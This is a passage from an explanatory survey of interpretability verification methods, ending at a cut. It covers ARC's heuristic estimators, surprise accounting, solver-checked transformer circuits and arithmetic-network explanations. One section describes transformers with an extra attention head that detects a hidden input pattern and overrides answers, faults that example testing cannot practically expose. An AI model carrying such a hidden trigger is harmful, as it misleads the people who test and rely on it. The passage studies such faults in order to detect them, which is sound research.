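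Interpretability researchers already make such presumptions. If one neuron in an image model detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, a researcher usually explains the later neuron by the weights between the two. This explanation presumes that no third neuron cancels the signal, which a proof would have to show.

### The presumption of independence

The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). They propose estimating the average of X × Y as the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how the two quantities are related.

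The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Every step in this argument is a deduction except the presumption of independence.

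Further information can overturn the estimate. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the corrections known to Christiano and colleagues raise the estimate by about 30%. The largest correction accounts for x + 2 being odd whenever x is an odd prime, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random integer.

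Mathematicians have long argued this way informally. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, for example that an irrelevant argument leaves the guess unchanged, but knew of no procedure with all six. They did not require every valid new argument to improve the estimate. That property would be attractive, but they think a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose an estimate of a model's accuracy is correct only because it overlooks two effects that cancel, one that adds three percentage points and one that subtracts three. Accounting for just one of them would make the estimate wrong by three points.

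### An estimate for the model that finds the maximum

ARC has an estimate of this kind for a close relative of the maximum-of-four model. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) estimated the soft accuracy of a one-layer, attention-only transformer that picks the largest of ten different integers drawn from 64 possible values. Soft accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

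The calculation follows the path decomposition. For each possible maximum and last token, it computes the distribution of attention scores from the QK tables and stores it as ten representative values. This rounding is the only source of error up to this point. The next step treats the other tokens' scores as independent of each other, which gives a distribution for the attention weights. These are multiplied by the OV entries, treating each token's attention weight as independent of its OV entry. Finally, the calculation adds the direct path and converts the logits to probabilities.

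Attention weights and OV entries are not independent, because the same token determines both. Suppose the maximum is 52 and another position in the list is equally likely to hold 51 or 3. Token 51 gets an attention weight of 0.2 and has an OV entry of 20 for output 51, while token 3 has 0 for both. The position adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the logit for 51 half the time, so it adds 2 on average. Multiplying the averages, as if the two were independent, gives only 0.1 × 10 = 1. This halves the position's average contribution to the strongest wrong answer, so the model looks more accurate than it is.

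Wu found a small error in that direction. For the fully trained model, the estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because a calculation that overlooks some sources of error will also give a nearly correct answer when the model is nearly perfect. Wu ran a harder test on 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every weight. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu did not trace the cause, though separating attention from output would contribute to it.

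For lists of ten numbers from the same range, the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 91.4%, while the true accuracy was 99.88%. The comparison is rough because Wu's lists contain no repeated numbers, which rules out lists with several copies of the runner-up, the hardest kind for the idealised model. Even so, approximating the error terms gets much closer to the true accuracy than bounding them does.

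### Competing with random sampling

An estimate comes without a guarantee, so we need another way to tell a good one from a guess. Even 10% counts as a mechanistic estimate of accuracy for a model that chooses among ten outputs, though it is a very poor estimate.

As a more practical test, ARC compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a model's true accuracy is 0.953, running it on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000), or about 0.0067. Halving that error takes four times as many inputs. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as those 1,000 runs should be wrong by no more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. One estimate could be that close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many models, either trained from different random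 starting points or made by adding noise to one model's weights.

Sampling is hard to beat by this measure. A sample of 400 lists would estimate the soft accuracy of any of Wu's noisy models with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which equals the structural estimator's average overshoot. Wu did not compare the two methods using equal amounts of computation.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling with the same computation, provided it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. In an early version, the explanation could simply state the network's accuracy. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to answer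 many randomly chosen questions about the network from a single explanation.

The argument for the conjecture is that if a network's average output differs from what simple assumptions predict by more than chance can explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible. Once the explanation includes that structure, an estimator based on chosen calculations should do at least as well as one that samples inputs at random.

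ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on highly structured networks. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply them.

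"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the conjecture isn't fully precise. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose that simple presumptions predict an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while ARC's rule gives only 100/2^n, because nothing in the known structure connects those inputs with the rest. ARC accepts this counterintuitive estimate because it expects that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why. The estimator should have to receive that explanation before it can return 1.

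### Counting surprise

ARC's other yardstick, surprise accounting, measures how much luck an explanation leaves in place. The unit is the bit. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of a quarter carries two. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's performance still is for someone who knows those facts.

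ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and, for no obvious reason, outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. Without any explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss that came up "true", so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate instead of an AND gate takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), and the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two is always true. No surprise remains, and the total is the 23 bits it took to check that the gates match.

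ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, applies 10 bits. If an explanation relies on more lucky facts than training could have selected for, some of them probably share a cause that the explanation leaves out. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Even a table of memorised answers can count as full understanding if no other explanation has less surprise.

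Wu had not done this accounting for the maximum-finding model, but strongly suspected that the estimate would exceed its budget. A fairly accurate estimate can therefore still fall short of full understanding. The accounting also depends on which alternatives one considers. The OR gate counts as one bit only because ARC assumed that every gate had to be either AND or OR.

### A network with ten parameters

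The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network processes its input one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update a short list of numbers called the hidden state. It has no attention, so it has no QK or OV circuits.

These networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence drawn from the standard normal distribution. The smallest that ARC analysed reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. Its hidden state h has two neurons, which start at zero. Each step computes

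new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

where x is the next number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A third matrix converts the final state into a logit for each position. The three matrices contain 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters.

ARC used its analysis to build a version by hand that has perfect accuracy and whose weights are all 1 or −1. It works by subtracting one number from the other. On the sequence 3, 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first number. At the second step, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2 and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output weights turn the state (2, 0) into logits of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. On 5, 3, the final state is (0, 2) and the logits swap.

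The trained network does nearly the same thing. Let Δ be its logit for the second position minus its logit for the first. It should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. ReLU either passes a value on or blocks it, so as long as the same neurons are active, Δ is a linear function:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients are positive, and they change when a neuron switches on or off. The network has no biases, so these changes divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin.

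In four of the wedges, the larger coefficient guarantees that Δ has the right sign. For instance, if both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger, Δ must be negative when a₁ is also larger than a₀. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. There the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2^11. The network changes its answer on the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is tilted slightly from x₀ = x₁, and it errs only on inputs between the two lines.

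The slopes of the lines differ by about 1/2,048, which makes the angle between them about 1/4,096 of a radian. The gap appears on both sides of the origin, so the error region covers 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs for similar precision.

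The surprise comes to 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2^11 in each of two wedges | 22 |

Almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising after this. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But ARC did not measure the optimisation, so its conclusion depends partly on judgement, even for this tiny network.

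### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Checking the wedges one by one works only because there are six of them. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a much longer network the surprise of checking them all would exceed the number of bits in the weights.

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes sequences of three numbers and gets 98.5% of them right. ARC used approximate symmetries among its 32 parameters to avoid repeating similar checks, and derived two estimates of its accuracy that use different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. A version of the network improved by hand gets 99.99% right.

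With 16 hidden neurons, sequences of ten numbers and 432 parameters, the third network is too large for this approach. It gets 95.3% of sequences right. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job and found five:

- One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest.
- Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.
- Three compute a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. One takes the maximum of all the numbers so far, one leaves out the second most recent number, and one leaves out the third most recent. All of these maxima count zero as an extra number, so they never fall below it.

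Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives 5, and leaving out either of the others gives 9. Comparing these maxima shows the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

The handmade network performs the task well, but it doesn't explain the trained network. It has six more neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in it. Most of the 11 trained neurons without a known function are densely connected, which makes them harder to isolate. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. ARC has not turned any of this into an adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy. It has set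 a public challenge to find a method that matches the squared error of random sampling on this network using the same amount of computation.

Readers of the post tried to estimate accuracy this way. One modelled the activity of four neurons using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons, but the reader left most of the others unexamined. Keane found that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that almost any ablation greatly reduces its accuracy. When ARC asked for correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step and combined the steps into linear maps, but was unsure whether this was what ARC wanted. Neither attempt produced an accuracy estimate to compare with sampling, and no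 solution from people or AI systems appears to have been published since.

### Better estimates for random networks

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied stacks of fully connected layers with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They wanted to estimate each network's average output without running it on any input.

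Their method describes the activity at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The method computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and the mean of the final output is its estimate. Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a more accurate estimate.

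For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of that size would nearly always contain no such event.

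These results support the matching sampling principle only in an easy case. Random weights keep the activity close to a normal distribution, so low-order cumulants are enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order departures from normality can matter much more in a trained network. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, still missing, would be a way to update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

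Deep random networks are still difficult too. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve its methods. Entrants could use any approach, including sampling, and any help from AI. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers. The entrant who blogs as jamesrahenry reported in August, before the final scores were out, that methods built on carefully chosen samples had done better than pure formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have placed about fifth. In nearly all the late write-ups, entrants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction.

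### Unreadable explanations and unnoticed errors

A good estimate need not come with an explanation that people can follow. The estimates for random networks are excellent, even though those networks have not learned an algorithm that an explanation could describe. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written for an algorithm to use, and perhaps to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". Under this approach, a description such as "it attends to larger tokens and copies them" matters only if it improves the estimate.

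The more serious objection is that when an estimate misses some structure, it can be wrong without any warning. A compact proof that misses some structure still gives a true guarantee, though a weaker one. Attaching a probability to the estimate doesn't help, because the probability covers only chance variation, not relationships that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues point out that their method would assign a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

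ARC aims to search for structure thoroughly enough that little is likely to remain undiscovered. That may not be possible from the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. Studying a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled like this. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

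## Checking circuits with automated solvers

ARC's estimates cover a network's performance over all inputs but can be wrong without warning. Other researchers prefer much narrower claims that they can be certain of. In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the independent researcher Neel Somani argues that an explanation should be a precise claim about every input in a limited set, called a domain. Software can then confirm the claim or find an input that violates it. Somani compares this to software engineering, where engineers can prove that one of a web browser's routines handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. Somani doesn't require an explanation to be unique, and considers it out of reach to prove that a large language model will never produce harmful output.

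### What a solver does

A solver takes a list of equations, inequalities and logical conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check a claim about a circuit, researchers give the solver the circuit's arithmetic, the range of allowed inputs and the opposite of the claim. Any values that satisfy all three are a counterexample. If the solver proves there are none, the claim is true for every allowed input.

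Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs ReLU(a − b) + b, and we want to prove that the output is always the larger number. The solver searches for a pair where it isn't. If a − b is zero or more, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output is a, which is at least as large as b. If a − b is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero and the output is b, which is larger than a. Neither case contains a counterexample, so two checks prove the claim for infinitely many pairs. If the trained network instead multiplied the ReLU's output by 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0, where the output is 0.9 instead of 1.

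A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n linear cases. Solvers can discard many of them at once, but on large networks they may run out of time or return "unknown". Ordinary transformers are harder still because they use operations that don't split into a few linear cases: attention scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, softmax uses exponentials, and layer normalisation divides by a square root.

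### Four claims about a small circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, therefore trained transformers built from parts that are easier to encode. These models use sparsemax instead of softmax. Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores into weights that sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear and gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero.

The smallest model has about 8,000 parameters and learned two tasks. One is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The other is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. Somani extracted a circuit for each task by setting all other connections, or edges, to zero, and then checked four properties. These properties concern only the choice between the two candidate tokens, not the rest of the vocabulary.

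- Agreement: on every input in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Invariance: changing irrelevant parts of the input never changes the choice.
- Edge necessity: for every edge in the circuit, there is at least one input on which setting that edge to zero changes the choice.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream vector shifts by up to a set amount, ε.

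The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six, and both passed all four checks. Running the circuits on all 128 inputs, with and without each edge, would be enough to check the first three properties, but not robustness, because there are infinitely many possible shifts.

In a model without a final normalisation step, robustness depends on the margin. The choice is safe exactly when

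margin > ε × (sum of |unembedding weight for the correct token − unembedding weight for the wrong token|)

where the sum runs over the coordinates of the vector. The right-hand side is the most that any allowed shift can reduce the margin. With a margin of 3 and a sum of 200, for example, the choice survives any shift below 0.015.

Somani's first design had a normalisation step built from linear pieces. When Somani retrained it, the proof method returned "unknown" on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, even for shifts of 0.001, although no shift that changed an answer was found. A model without normalisation passed. An "unknown" result therefore reflects the limits of the proof method and is not evidence of a fault in the circuit.

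### Replacing learned attention with programs

Somani next replaced the learned attention in these circuits with short programs that assign attention using only the tokens' identities and positions. For example, a program might give all the attention to the opening quotation mark. The attention weights are fixed once the input is fixed, so the solver doesn't have to encode query-key products. The program replaces the QK circuit, while the head's value and output matrices remain learned.

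The altered model had to be retrained to recover its performance. Plain retraining restored the right answers, but other parts of the network took over the computation, so the model no longer depended on the programs. Somani then changed the training so that each replaced head mattered individually, and part of the mechanism moved to a later head. The circuits depended on the programs only after Somani also suppressed the programs together during training and replaced the new head with a program. They then passed all four checks.

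Anyone who installed a readable program, retrained the model and measured only its accuracy would have missed this problem and concluded that the program was doing the task.

### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and removed its layer normalisation at little cost in performance. Before building anything, Somani looked for circuits already present in the model. Each round selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts:

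| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, though this was measured rather than formally proved. It had 340 edges and included all 144 heads, so it hardly narrowed down where the behaviour comes from. Both tasks require the same algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type, so the difference between the circuits must lie in how training spread the two behaviours across the network.

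Somani decided to build an exact quote circuit instead. The domain was the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single quotes and half with double. Programs replaced two of the heads, but retraining the whole model failed again. One version answered every prompt correctly, and still did with both programs removed.

The reason is that the model already had a backup route before any program was inserted. With the two heads set to zero, it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. This route resembles the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

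Somani solved this by freezing every weight outside the program heads and training only those heads' value and output matrices. Setting those heads to zero removes everything this training changed, so the training cannot have created a new bypass. One of the two heads then proved unnecessary, which left three edges: the token embeddings feed the first MLP, the MLP feeds the program head, and the program head feeds the logits.

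This circuit passed all four checks on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Removing any one edge changes the choice on 640 prompts, which are all the prompts of one quote type. The choice stays the same under any shift of up to 0.015 in each coordinate of the final vector.

### What the verified circuit establishes

Somani stresses that the verified model was built and calibrated for the purpose. The result does not show that the original model's attention follows the program, or that the original model contains any three-edge circuit for the task. The backup route also remains, so the model mostly does not need the three edges, although the circuit does. The guarantee covers only the 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them, a short artificial input.

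At this scale, the solver only had to do exact arithmetic, with no search, because each prompt fixes the attention weights and determines which linear piece of every activation function applies. By Gross and colleagues' standard, this is closer to a brute-force proof than a compact one, because every additional prompt needs its own calculation. The check does go beyond running the model on each prompt, because it covers infinitely many shifts. It uses exact fractions, while the real model rounds, but their candidate logits differed by at most about 0.00000001.

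Another of Somani's experiments better shows what a search for counterexamples can add. It left the model's circuit unchanged and used a solver to compare a proposed program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit. For a quote-tracking task, the program matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token input, a quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit chooses a single quote and the program chooses a double quote. For a bracket-counting task, the solver confirmed that the program matched the imitation network over the whole domain. Both results strictly apply to the imitation network, which matched the circuit throughout that domain.

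### Matching a vision model over whole regions

Verification can also start from the original network, without rebuilding it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits guaranteed to agree with small vision models on every image in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph.

Their method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a solver specialised for neural networks, then looks for an image in the region on which the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It accepts a removal only if the verifier certifies that no such image exists. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked agreement only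 on sample images:

| Image set | Robust circuits, sample check | Average size, sample check | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The search method guarantees that all the verified circuits are robust. Most circuits found from samples, however, fail to match the network on some input very close to the images used to find them. The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but they take minutes to find, compared with less than half a second for the others.

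Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. They require the circuit to work for every combination of values those components can take for images in the region, instead of setting the components to zero or an average. This resembles pessimal ablation but considers only values the network can produce. Of the circuits found using zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% met this standard, depending on the image set.

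Both guarantees establish that a circuit matches its network, but not what the circuit's components detect or how they work together. A person could therefore have a fully verified circuit and still not know its algorithm.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Wang and colleagues required a circuit to contain no irrelevant parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four exact versions of this requirement, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute

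v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components by XOR. Two equal values cancel out, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Since v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
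| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if any one component is removed, but it still works if v₂ and v₃ are both removed, because they only cancel each other. Somani's edge necessity amounts to local minimality, meaning that no single edge can be removed, so in general it cannot rule out redundant groups of edges. This limitation matters little for Somani's three-edge chain, because removing any edge cuts the only path.

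Stronger grades of minimality take more checks to establish. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit can take a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while finding a locally minimal one may take a number that grows with the square of the size. A single pass through the components guarantees subset-minimality if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition because v₁ works alone but v₁ with v₂ does not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the condition holds when a circuit must satisfy both of their robustness guarantees, if the replacement values cover a wide enough range and can occur in any combination.

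Even the smallest working circuit may not be the one the network uses. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Testing each step of an explanation

A program can give the same answers as a network while taking different steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed four axioms to catch this. Their framework uses two translations, one from the network's activity to the concepts in the explanation and one back again. The axioms require that:

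- running the explanation from the start up to any step gives the same result as the network's activity at that point;
- each step of the explanation, given the network's own activity just before it, gives the right next result;
- replacing the network up to any step with the explanation leaves the final answer unchanged;
- replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

Each axiom allows an error rate, which Palumbo and colleagues estimate from sample inputs and report as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical and applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. The axioms about whole runs are needed because errors can accumulate. Five steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 5%.

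The main example is a two-layer transformer that takes a logical formula with five true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment of values makes it true. The first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against particular assignments, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. With the simpler one, the explanation gave a different answer from the model on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the more detailed one. But the simpler description was wrong about which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more detailed one. If they had compared only final answers, the simpler description would have looked better, even though it fits the network's internal state less well.

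The result also depends on how closely the internal states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested one step of the explanation of a model that does modular addition. The step matched on every test input when they counted states with the same later effects as equal, but on none when they compared the states' numerical values rounded to one decimal place.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

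Palumbo and colleagues test an existing explanation. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead derive a program from a transformer's weights. RASP is a family of programming languages whose commands mirror a transformer's operations: selecting positions, combining information from them and transforming each position separately.

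They proved that their version of RASP can reproduce a GPT-2-style transformer exactly if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation without changing the output. For the first layer, the translation closely follows the path decomposition and splits each attention score into the same four products of token and position. Translating deeper models produces enormous programs, because every route through the network needs its own variable. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

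The next stage removes lines that have little effect and replaces learned tables with simple rules where possible. This reduced the 16-million-line program to three lines, which count the characters and give the most frequent one the highest logit. It also reduced the 56-line program for a one-layer model of the same task to an equivalent program.

The theorem does not cover these short programs, but the exact translation is far too long to read. Huang and colleagues accept a short program without a proof if it gives the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of random test inputs.

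The method worked mainly on models that could handle inputs longer than those in training. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where models had this ability and on 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed on all six tasks and languages where models lacked the ability. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models with this ability often run simple programs. They acknowledge that the method can miss a short program, so a failure doesn't prove that a model has none.

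### When the domain changes

A solver's answer is exact within the declared domain but does not cover inputs outside it. The choice of examples can also determine which circuit researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem by running a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components that the search selects consistently. The method can then guarantee, with a stated level of confidence, that these components would remain in the circuit if someone added, removed or swapped up to a certain number of examples. A circuit that is stable in this sense can still be wrong about inputs unlike any of the examples.

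Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that certifying a model by testing it on examples can take exponentially many of them. Testing more examples may therefore not be a practical way to extend a claim beyond its domain.

Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and choose 40 positions. These positions can hold 2^40 patterns, or about a trillion. For each pattern, there is a faulty model that gives wrong answers only on some strings with that pattern. Each test string has only one pattern at those positions, so it can expose at most one of these models. Anyone who cannot exclude the faulty models in advance needs at least a trillion tests to rule them all out.

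A faulty model needs only one more attention head in the last layer and six more coordinates in the residual stream than a correct one. The extra head detects a pattern in the input and overrides the answer. When only the smaller architecture is possible, some functions can be certified with a number of examples that grows polynomially with the length of the input. Once the extra head is possible, certifying every function the smaller architecture can compute requires exponentially many examples. The theorem applies to a simplified transformer with limited precision, in which attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions.

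Accepting a fixed percentage of errors brings the number of examples needed back down, but an error rate of 0.1% on 100-bit strings still allows about 10^27 wrong answers.

Ordinary training can produce similar faults without anyone planting them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. All the models they evaluated had passed extensive checks without an error. On new pairs of numbers, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made mistakes. The ten faulty 10-bit models each failed on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all of them, but random sampling would need about 3 million, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

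These results concern only evidence from inputs and answers. They do not rule out proofs that use the weights, which can be inspected for an extra head that responds to one pattern. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to intermediate computations, or counterexamples from a trusted verifier, might overcome the difficulty. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof already uses the weights, but it guarantees only an average accuracy, not that every answer is right.

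## When two explanations fit the same network

A test of explanations should be able to reject a plausible but wrong one. Networks trained on arithmetic are good for checking whether a test can do this, because researchers have published conflicting accounts of how they work.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, totals wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later learned to answer nearly all the others.

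According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

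The logit for each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. It is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

A single circle gives a small margin. On the clock, the answers 1 and 3 are only 30° from the correct answer, so they score 0.87. On a second circle, where each step from one number to the next covers 150°, the correct answer again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Summed over both circles, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1, so the margin rises from 0.13 to 1. The trained network uses five circles, each with a different step size, or "frequency".

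The evidence for this account is strong. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a significant size in the embeddings, and the later layers use five of them. A formula with one cosine for each of the five explains 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the loss on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

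The account doesn't fully explain the MLP. The identities require products such as cos A cos B, but the MLP's only non-linear operation is ReLU, which doesn't multiply values together. Nanda and colleagues found that quadratic formulas closely fit 433 of the 512 neurons, and that replacing those neurons with the formulas increased the loss by only 3%. The formulas describe what the neurons compute, but they don't explain how the neurons combine to produce the right cosines and sines.

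### Clock and pizza

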